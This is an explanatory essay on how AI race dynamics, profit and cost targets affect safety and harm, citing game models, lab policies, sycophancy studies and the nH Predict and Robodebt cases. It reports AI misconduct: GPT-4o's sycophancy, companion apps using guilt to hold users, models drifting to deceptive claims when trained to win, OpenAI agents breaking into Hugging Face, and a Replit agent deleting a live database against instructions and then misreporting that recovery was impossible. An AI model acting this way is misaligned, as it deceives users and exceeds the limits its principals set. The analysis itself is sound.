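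Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. But when teams already know their own capability, learning about rivals as well reduces the danger in the third row and increases it in the fourth. These results would be a weak basis for recommending secrecy, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

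In this model, a team that causes a disaster loses as much as everyone else, but it takes the risk anyway because a rival might win. Probably the most useful lesson of the exercise is that a company can behave recklessly even if it would suffer the consequences of an accident. The percentages mean nothing outside the model because they depend on the assumption that the winner takes everything, whereas several companies now sell competing AI models and the runner-up still makes money. The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down. If customers preferred the safer product, some precautions would raise a team's score.

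Enmity is perhaps the easiest of these quantities to change on purpose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies a promise by developers to share exceptionally large profits, using the version of the race in which all capabilities are known. If the losers receive part of the prize, developers have less reason to take risks to win it.

### When companies can hold back together

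*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the common view that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) is a prisoner's dilemma. On that view, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. The paper argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its supporters think, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race too. If so, racing may not be in the racer's own interest.

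Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five conditions that make cooperation more likely in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). An invented game shows what each condition does. Two companies each choose to be careful or hasty. If both are careful, each gets 6 points, and if both are hasty, each gets 2. If only one is hasty, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability q can expect 6q from care and 5q + 2(1 − q) from haste, so care is the better choice if q is above two-thirds.

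"High trust" means a higher q. "Low exposure" means that the only careful company does less badly. If it got 1 instead of 0, being careful would be the better choice whenever q was above one half. "Low advantage" means that the only hasty company gains little. If it got 7 instead of 5, a company would do better by being hasty no matter how much it trusted its rival. "Shared upside" raises the 6 and "shared downside" lowers the 2, and both make being careful more attractive.

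Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think companies sometimes misjudge these payoffs, for example by believing their interests conflict more than they do. Correcting the mistake would help without anyone changing the rules. But this assumes that the real payoffs resemble those in the first version of the game, not the one with the 7.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a similar choice over time. It responds to Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In the paper, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed. If the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that are level on safety cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. At intermediate levels of hazard, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on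 what each firm expects the other to do. A credible agreement could achieve most in this intermediate range.

Greater danger, faster safety research and greater patience all favour pacing in this model. But racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety research progresses almost as fast as development can go, so funding more safety research would not guarantee that the firms slow down.

### What people do in a race game

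All these models assume that the players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online, had each play a company developing a technology, and analysed the choices of 338 participants.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned more immediately, whatever the opponent did. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20 per cent chance of ending it. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending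 on the group. In the 90 per cent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a one in ten chance of keeping the winnings.

The main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance, failed. People took about as many risks when the maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the most robust was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the opponent, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

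The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being ahead was associated with fewer Unsafe choices when both players had just played Safe, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that their figures show associations and don't isolate causes.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that people take more risks in a race than they would alone. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it. A version in which it also hurt bystanders would be closer to AI deployment, and would test whether people care about harming others when a prize is at stake.

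### What waiting costs Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus shows how much a delayed release could cost a frontier developer. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of a recent quarter's revenue. Mowshowitz puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If the same proportion held then, about $13 billion came from recent models. A late launch wouldn't lose all of that, because customers could go on using the previous model. But many have no long-term contract and can stop paying at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

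Yeni Şafak cites an estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long. OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the prices of its Opus models by 20 per cent in September.

Anthropic's costs continue during a pause. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and some of the contracts run for ten years. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, which they probably are not, Anthropic would owe about $800 million a week whether or not it had a new model to sell.

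A long delay in releasing a model would reduce the paper wealth of the people who decide when to release it. The stakes of Anthropic's seven co-founders were worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Outside shareholders can't outvote them, but Anthropic has signalled that it may borrow, and lenders can refuse to lend to a company that has stopped growing.

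Anthropic told investors that its precautions might leave its models improving more slowly than those of less cautious competitors, Yeni Şafak reports. Companies fill prospectuses with warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one doesn't show that the precautions have put Anthropic at a disadvantage so far. Still, a developer has acknowledged in writing that safety and speed can conflict.

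### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. As a narrow exception, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk.

Version 3.0 went much further in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Similarly, when all capabilities are known in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader is careful when it is far ahead and becomes less careful as the gap narrows. No company has stayed far ahead lately, so the condition for a pause may seldom be met.

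A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the dangerous models arrive anyway, and the careful developer has less money for safety research and less influence over the others. Anthropic also believes it needs more powerful AI to make AI safer, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, which cites the prospectus. But every developer can argue that its competitors would continue if it stopped. Each may be right about what would happen if it stopped alone, but by all continuing, they create the race that each gives as its reason to continue.

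Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risk has really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the other developer. The last promise requires little of OpenAI if the other developer has almost no safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in the 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

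Whether such clauses make sense depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a model already on the market creates a 1 per cent chance that criminals will use it to cause a catastrophe. A second, equally capable model may add almost no risk, because the same criminals could already use the first. But if the danger is that a model malfunctions or escapes its operators' control, a company that invokes the clause to release a second model with its own 1 per cent chance raises the total to nearly 2 per cent.

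The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and the index relies on the judgment of seven outside experts, some of them well known for their concern about AI. Their grades are therefore open to dispute, but the changes to the pledges are much harder to dispute because the companies published both versions.

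Several companies have since said they would support a slowdown if everyone took part, but the institute observes that none offered to go first. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus the same way, except that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals do. Yet OpenAI held back its own models in August and September 2026 without waiting for a general agreement, so a company may sometimes do more than one would expect from its published policy.

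### How long companies test

The evidence that competition has shortened testing comes mostly from anonymous sources. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups had only days to assess its latest models, compared with months previously. The sources blamed pressure to release quickly. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

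Eight sources are much better than one, but readers can't tell what each of them saw, or whether a disagreement with management biased their account. OpenAI's explanation could also be true, since a computer can run in an afternoon a set of questions that once took a team several weeks. Automation helps less with open-ended testing, where a tester follows up something odd without knowing what they will find.

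Some public evidence supports this. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model that same month, wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with only simple software around it, and that further work might have revealed greater abilities. This shows that an outside tester wanted more time, but not why OpenAI set the schedule it did.

Anthropic has since told investors about a related problem. It now uses its own models to help develop new ones, and progress might outpace its ability to evaluate and safeguard them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Testers would then have less time relative to the amount they had to test, even if nobody shortened the schedule.

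### Whether safety sells

Profit can also give a company reasons to be careful. Businesses pay for models that work reliably, and accidents are expensive. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic's prospectus mentions dangerous abilities that may be discovered only after a launch, and the "significant expense" of then withdrawing or retraining the model. Anthropic also tells investors that its position on safety attracts business. If that is right, a developer that cuts corners to save time also loses customers.

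*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this kind of punishment in a race model. Two teams share a market in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions moves faster, but it earns nothing if the public finds out and refuses its product. As a made-up example, suppose skipping precautions makes a team one and a half times as fast as a careful rival, raising its market share from 50 to 60 per cent. Ignoring the cost of precautions and any prize for finishing first, skipping them lowers the team's expected earnings if the chance of exposure is above one in six.

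Customers can penalise a developer only for failures they can detect. A furniture retailer will soon notice if its chatbot invents a returns policy. It cannot tell whether the developer thoroughly tested if the model would help someone make biological weapons, and a failure there would probably hurt other people. Competition may therefore be fairly effective at pushing developers to make reliable products, but do much less to prevent harm to outsiders, which a developer's profit calculation already leaves out.

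Anthropic's commercial lead has several possible explanations. The company received the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, a C+, and in June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed it ahead of OpenAI and xAI. But Axios attributed the lead largely to Anthropic's early focus on business customers. Yeni Şafak reports that on Vercel, a platform for software developers, Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of spending although open models processed more than half of the text in August. These customers were evidently willing to pay more for Claude, but the reason may have been safety or just that it writes better code.

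Anthropic lost defence contracts because of its limits on military use, so a safety position can lose customers too. The third quarter of 2026 also fits poorly with the claim that accidents reduce revenue. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, yet according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI over those months. He attributes this mainly to how good customers found the models. OpenAI might have grown even faster without the break-in, but its customers don't seem to have left in large numbers.

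An accident can also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, which would damage its own business. The companies therefore share an interest in one another's safety, but the one responsible for an accident leaves its competitors to bear part of the damage.

### What would show whether profit helps

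Better records of testing would help show whether competition harms safety. The number of days spent testing is a poor measure because automation can shorten a good test. Counting the serious faults that emerge after each release and that longer testing could have caught would be more informative. Researchers could then compare launches that closely followed a rival's with launches at quieter times. If those that followed a rival's had no more faults than the others, the case that competition harms safety would be much weaker. For this comparison, companies would have to disclose when they finished training each model, when testers got access and what the testers found, even for launches that went well.

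One test of whether customers reward safety is how they respond to an incident that doesn't affect their own service. If they move to a more careful competitor with similar price and quality, they are rewarding more than reliability. A harder test would be a safeguard that protects only people who aren't customers and makes the product slightly worse for those who are, such as a filter that sometimes blocks legitimate biology questions. If a developer kept that filter for a year after its main competitor had removed one, and lost no business, that would be good evidence that profit and safety can go together. If it lost customers and then weakened the filter, that would be evidence against this.

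## How revenue and cost targets shape the harms that follow

Customers can reward a company for a harmful product if they enjoy using it. A company that earns more from frequent use tends to build products that keep people coming back, even when those products are bad for them. An organisation with cost targets saves money when software replaces or hurries a person's judgement, but the people being judged suffer the consequences of the mistakes.

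The way a chatbot company makes money determines how closely its revenue follows use. If a customer pays a flat monthly fee, an extra hour of conversation adds to the company's computing costs and brings in nothing, unless it makes the customer more likely to renew. If the company sells advertising, an extra hour lets it show more adverts. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT for some users. It promised that adverts would not influence answers and that it would not design the product to maximise time spent. Outsiders can't easily check the second promise, because a change that makes people happier with a chatbot will often also keep them using it longer.

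### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter users too much "sycophancy".

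A week later OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It explains that the company trains a model to favour replies that score well on several "reward signals", such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Training ChatGPT on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also like replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account doesn't describe an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the update's other changes.

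OpenAI's tests before launch mostly looked good. Its automated evaluations gave no cause for concern. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed this risk for some time and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy.

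OpenAI had to weigh good test results against a few experts' unease. It launched because users in the trial had responded well, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

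OpenAI attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback and didn't mention revenue. A charity that trained a chatbot on thumbs-up clicks could have made the same mistake. Still, a company that needs users to return has an extra reason to trust a test in which they liked the product, and OpenAI's A/B tests also track how much people use a model. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the change suggests that it wouldn't keep just anything users enjoyed. But public complaints had made the flattery embarrassing by then, so it is hard to know what OpenAI would have done about a subtler version that nobody noticed.

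### What flattery does to people who like it

Subtler flattery seems to be common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models on several kinds of request for advice. For one test, the researchers chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In each of these posts, other readers had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. Reddit voters are not a moral authority, and they probably reflect American norms, but a model that sides with the user against them this often is not giving a neutral second opinion.

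The researchers then ran two experiments to test how such advice affects people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which most human readers thought they were wrong. Each read either a flattering AI reply or one that agreed with the human readers. Compared with the second group, those who read the flattering reply gave ratings 62 per cent higher for being in the right and 28 per cent lower for willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

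In the other, more realistic experiment, another 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers set up one version to be sycophantic and another not to be. The effects were in the same direction but smaller. On a seven-point scale, participants who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to make amends. Its replies also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be part of the reason.

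In both experiments, participants rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trains its model on such ratings would push it towards flattery without anyone deciding to.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment to the version published in *Science*, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, and the harmful effects remained. Stanford University (2026) quotes Cheng's worry that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations. The experiments don't test this, because they measured what people intended just after reading or talking to a model. Nobody checked whether the participants later apologised or came back to the chatbot. To learn whether flattery raises revenue, researchers would need to compare how many customers renew after months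 with a more or less flattering version, and only the companies have those figures.

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an AI friend or partner, provide more direct evidence of attempts to keep people chatting. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues studied 1,200 real farewells on popular apps. The companion responded to 37 per cent of them with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving. Others hinted at something the user would miss, or described the companion physically holding the user back.

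Four experiments then tested the tactics in controlled chats, and people stayed longer than they had meant to. After saying goodbye, they engaged up to 14 times as much as they did when the companion let them go. Curiosity and anger explained this better than enjoyment did. Participants who felt manipulated were also more inclined to give up the app, so the tactics may lengthen a session but still lose the customer.

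The timing of these replies makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. A flattering answer might be an attempt to help, but making users feel guilty as they try to leave doesn't help them. Still, the study can't show whether a company designed these replies or whether its model picked them up from human conversation and the company left them in. One wellness app, Flourish, used none of the tactics, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

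These are mostly mild effects on ordinary users. The far more serious claims in lawsuits over users' deaths depend on the facts of each case, and the experiments can't settle them.

### Training a model to win

A company can also train a model directly on what sells. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

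For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing messages. Another AI model played twenty people with different personalities, who each chose the message they preferred. The first model was then trained to write more messages like the winner. In a second version, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou never rewarded a model for lying, and they instructed the models to stay truthful. Afterwards they used a third model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for falsehoods and other problems.

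The table gives some results for the version that used the audience's comments. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean the trained model did no better than the original.

| Model and task | Win rate against the original | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
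| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

False claims increased in five of the six rows. The largest increase, for Qwen on social media, is 189 per cent in relative terms, or about three extra false posts in every hundred. That might hardly matter for a single shop, but a platform that published a million such posts would have about 31,000 more false ones. Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular, so competition for attention doesn't always produce falsehoods.

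The paper's abstract overstates how closely gains and harms are linked. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the paper's tables show that these figures come from different versions of the training. The version with the larger sales gain, 6.3 per cent, increased deception by only 5.7 per cent.

El and Zou also asked real people to choose between sales pitches from the trained and original versions of Llama. People preferred the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent, so the improvement extended beyond the simulated audience. But this doesn't show that the false claims persuaded anyone. The training may have made the pitches livelier, and slightly less accurate as a side effect. A useful follow-up would be to remove every false pitch before training. If the model then sold just as well, a seller could advertise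 honestly and keep the gains by fact-checking the training pitches. If its win rate fell back to 50 per cent, the seller would be profiting from the falsehoods.

### An insurer and a predicted discharge date

When an insurer stops paying for an elderly patient's nursing home, the financial target is to spend less. The patient has fewer options than a shopper, who can at least return a badly described watch case.

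Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance, mostly for people over 65. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, adjusted for the member's health. The insurer must spend a minimum share of its income on care, but within that limit it gains whenever care costs less than expected. A shorter stay in a rehabilitation centre therefore saves it money.

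UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, paid more than $1 billion for naviHealth in 2020, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. naviHealth's products included nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need care by comparing them with records of earlier patients.

An estimate like this can help a family plan, but its effect on patients depends on how staff are required to use it. InsuranceNewsNet recounts an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported on internal documents that set clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm predicted. For a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an employee's average across many patients, the employee had more leeway in any single case, but would still have to offset extra days for one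 patient with shorter stays for others.

The families of two deceased members sued in 2023. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), they allege that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used the program to deny coverage in violation of the members' insurance agreements. In their complaint, quoted in BenefitsPRO (2025), they claim that elderly patients are "prematurely kicked out of care facilities nationwide" because the model's output conflicts with their doctors' judgment.

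The complaint also states that patients win more than 90 per cent of appeals against these denials, and that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. The first figure covers only denials that were appealed, although people often repeat it as the program's error rate. Patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the denials that nobody challenged may have been wrong much less often. The second figure is in some ways more worrying because, if it is correct, an insurer could lose nearly every appeal and still save money on almost every wrongful denial.

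UnitedHealth rejects the accusation. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the company says that medical directors make all coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that the tool only suggests what care a patient should receive.

This could be literally true and the families' complaint could still be valid. A medical director may sign every denial, but if the staff who prepare the cases have a goal of matching the prediction, the director will mostly see cases that already match it. It would help to know how often directors approved stays well beyond the predicted date, and what happened to the employees who recommended them.

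No court has decided whether the program denied people care they were entitled to. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let the families pursue two, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The contract claim concerns whether UnitedHealth kept its promises to members, so the families might win it without proving that nH Predict was inaccurate. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over internal documents. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) explains that the order lets the families look into how the algorithm works and whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgement, but doesn't settle the merits. The case was still going in August, when UnitedHealth gave notice that it would ask to change its formal answer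 to the complaint (UnitedHealth Group, *Notice of Hearing on Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026).

Figures that a US Senate subcommittee obtained from the insurers are better evidence that something changed at UnitedHealth. The subcommittee reported in October 2024 that the company refused 10.9 per cent of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022, a period in which it was automating more of its reviews. These figures don't prove that nH Predict caused the rise or that the extra refusals were wrong, but the families' account would be much weaker if the rate had stayed flat.

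### A scheme with no shareholders

The insurer's profits do not seem to be the whole explanation, because Australia's welfare administration, a public agency, did something similar between 2015 and 2019 under a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

Australians on unemployment benefits report their income every fortnight, and their benefit depends on what they earned that fortnight. The tax office holds only annual figures. Robodebt divided a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

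Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half. While on benefits, he correctly reports that he is earning nothing. Tax office records show that he earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would record A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight he was on benefits, and would claim money back. Averaging was unlikely to create false debts for people with steady jobs all year, but they were also unlikely to have claimed unemployment benefits.

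Officials had previously checked such mismatches by hand, often by contacting employers, and handled around 20,000 cases a year. Automation raised this to as many as 20,000 a week. The agency now left it to recipients to disprove a debt, and they might need payslips from several years earlier to do so. If they didn't reply, the averaged figure stood. The government's 2015 budget had already counted on savings of more than A$1 billion.

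Government lawyers had advised before the launch that the law did not permit debts based on this kind of averaging. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal reached the same conclusion in individual appeals. The government didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court. Because the tribunal doesn't publish such decisions, other recipients never heard of them, and the scheme continued until a Federal Court case stopped it in 2019. By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission, which could compel ministers and officials to testify, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023.

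| | UnitedHealth and nH Predict | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Who gained from the savings | The insurer and its shareholders | The government's budget |
| What the software did | Predicted how long a patient would need care | Averaged a year's income over 26 fortnights |
| What staff did with the result | Had a goal of staying within 1% of it, according to STAT | Often nothing, as the system raised the debt itself |
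| Who had to show that it was wrong | The patient, by appealing | The recipient, with old payslips |
| How far the facts are established | Mostly allegations, with the lawsuit continuing | A court case and a royal commission |

The agency running Robodebt had a savings target, even though it had no shareholders or competitors. It could count the savings immediately, but it would learn of a mistake only if the affected person found it, proved it and persisted. The insurer's position looks similar if the families are right. In both cases, the people affected were old, ill or short of money, and so less able than most to fight a long appeal.

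This kind of harm can occur without a profit motive or sophisticated software. Robodebt used simple arithmetic. In a Dutch case from the same period, the tax authority, which also had no shareholders, used a machine-learning model to select childcare benefit claims for checks. The model gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. Officials demanded that many families repay entire benefits over small errors, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

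Profit may still have contributed to the harm in the insurance case. The Australian government expected political credit for being tough on welfare fraud, which may have influenced ministers much as profit influences executives. An insurer's incentive could also last longer, because a change of government doesn't remove it. Researchers could better test how much profit adds by comparing how soon for-profit and non-profit insurers that use the same prediction software cut off care for similar patients. If there was no difference, reformers would do better to focus on savings goals and weak appeals than on ownership.

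Australia refunded hundreds of millions of dollars and also paid compensation, so Robodebt was bad even for the budget. The officials who promised the savings in 2015 had set aside nothing for these payments. Decision-makers who expect to bear only a small share of a harm may underestimate that share, and someone else may be in charge when payment is due.

### How incident databases count causes

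We can't learn from single cases how often harm comes from a human decision and how often from the behaviour of an AI system. Several projects have tried to count, and at first sight their results suggest that the AI is more often to blame.

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI and includes labels for the main cause of each incident. The label is "AI" for 699 incidents (about 71 per cent of those labelled), "human" for 281 and "other" for 8.

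The database labels a cause "AI" when the harm arises from something the system itself does, such as generating harmful content, and "human" when it comes from, for example, someone's choice of poor training data, malicious design or improper use. The GPT-4o episode would fit either label, because the model wrote the flattering replies but people at OpenAI added the reward signal and approved the launch. With nH Predict, a coder could pick the prediction or the goal that managers set for following it. The label records which of these the coder considers the main cause. It doesn't identify who could have prevented the harm, so the 71 per cent is not a measure of how often no person was at fault.

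The labels come from a scheme that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) developed for a different purpose in *The AI risk repository*. They collected 1,725 risks from 74 published lists of what could go wrong with AI and coded those that were described clearly enough. They attributed 42 per cent to AI systems and 38 per cent to human decisions. The other 21 per cent arose from an interaction between the two or had no clear cause. These are percentages of entries in documents, so a risk that five authors mention counts five times even if it never happens. The repository doesn't record how likely or how severe any of the risks is.

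"Other" makes up a fifth of the risks but under 1 per cent of the incidents. An incident report usually describes a specific system doing a specific thing, which may make it easier to name one cause. A language model assigned the incident labels, and it may also have named a cause when the case was unclear.

A related project has labelled 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The initiative's timeline shows that the share attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that somebody caused on purpose. The most likely reason is fraud. Criminals impersonate people using systems that generate video, voices or images, and these systems account for around half of all reported incidents. An earlier summary, the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, attributed 57 per cent of the incidents from 2025 to malicious actors, compared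 with 35 per cent across all years.

AI systems may not have become better behaved over that time. An entry exists only if someone notices a harm, connects it to AI and reports it. A fake video of a celebrity selling an investment is easy to notice and makes a good news story, but a patient whose insurer stops paying may not know that software was involved. Someone who gets bad advice from a flattering chatbot probably gives it a good rating instead of reporting it.

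Uneven reporting can greatly distort the totals in an incident database. Suppose that AI contributes to 1,000 scams and 1,000 wrongful denials of care in a year, and that people report one scam in ten but only one denial in a hundred. The database would then contain 100 scams and 10 denials, and anyone who took it for a representative sample of all harm would conclude that scams were ten times as common. The totals also don't reflect the size of each incident, since a scheme like Robodebt, with more than 400,000 victims, can be a single entry, just like one fake video.

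The MIT team warns that reporting is voluntary and that its figures are only indicative. The reports are good for finding examples and spotting new kinds of harm. To find out how often a particular system harms people, someone also has to look at cases that nobody complained about. A regulator could pay independent doctors to review a random sample of an insurer's denials, including those that nobody appealed.

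## The argument that people and companies, not AI systems, are to blame

When an incident database gives AI as the main cause of a harm, the label doesn't settle who is to blame. According to the operator argument, the blame belongs to people or organisations. The idea is much older than today's AI. IBM reportedly taught its staff in 1979 that nobody can hold a computer accountable, and that a computer should therefore never make a management decision. Philosophers and computer scientists have since defended different parts of the argument, which together look like this:

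1. Only an agent that can answer for its conduct can deserve blame.
2. Present AI systems cannot answer for their conduct.
3. People chose the system's purpose, safeguards and use, and they gained from those choices.
4. Naming the system as the culprit hides those choices.
5. So blame for the harm belongs to the operators.

The conclusion is slightly too strong, because the premises support only the claim that if anyone deserves blame, it is an operator. Even if the machine can't be blamed, the operators may have chosen carefully, and the harm may have come from a fault nobody could have foreseen. Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when a harm seems to call for blame but no person meets the conditions for it.

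### Why a machine cannot answer for what it does

In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson tested computers against the five conditions of the traditional philosophical account of action. An agent must have an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and an intention to act. The agent must do something outwardly, and the internal state must cause that behavior. The behavior must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone who can be helped or harmed.

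A computer that switches off a patient's life support meets every condition except the one about the internal state. Johnson argues that computers have no mental states, and in particular no intention to act that arises from freedom. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, but only John shoots her. The difference is that John formed the intention to shoot, and he was free not to.

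Some people reply that programs that learn can also behave unpredictably, so they may be free in some sense. Johnson answers that we have no way of knowing whether this resembles human freedom. Her answer is a good reason not to treat computers as moral agents now, but it only weakly supports her conclusion that they can never be moral agents. By contrast, Brey (2014) thinks some advanced future systems may resemble human moral agents in their capacity to deliberate. The operator argument depends only on the claim that present systems are not moral agents.

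Another defence of that claim doesn't depend on free will. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), hold that being responsible for something means that other people can properly demand to know your reasons and intentions. It makes sense to resent a captain who gets drunk and wrecks a ship, but not to resent an autopilot.

Unlike an autopilot, a chatbot can produce something that looks like an explanation. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a user's live database in 2025, although he had told it not to touch live data. When he asked whether he could recover the records, the agent wrongly told him that restoring the earlier version would not work, but he recovered them himself.

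Text like this would be an account of the system's reasons only if it matched what caused the behaviour and the system had something at stake if others found those reasons unacceptable. If researchers showed that a model's explanations reliably matched the causes of its behaviour, that would weaken the second defence but not Johnson's.

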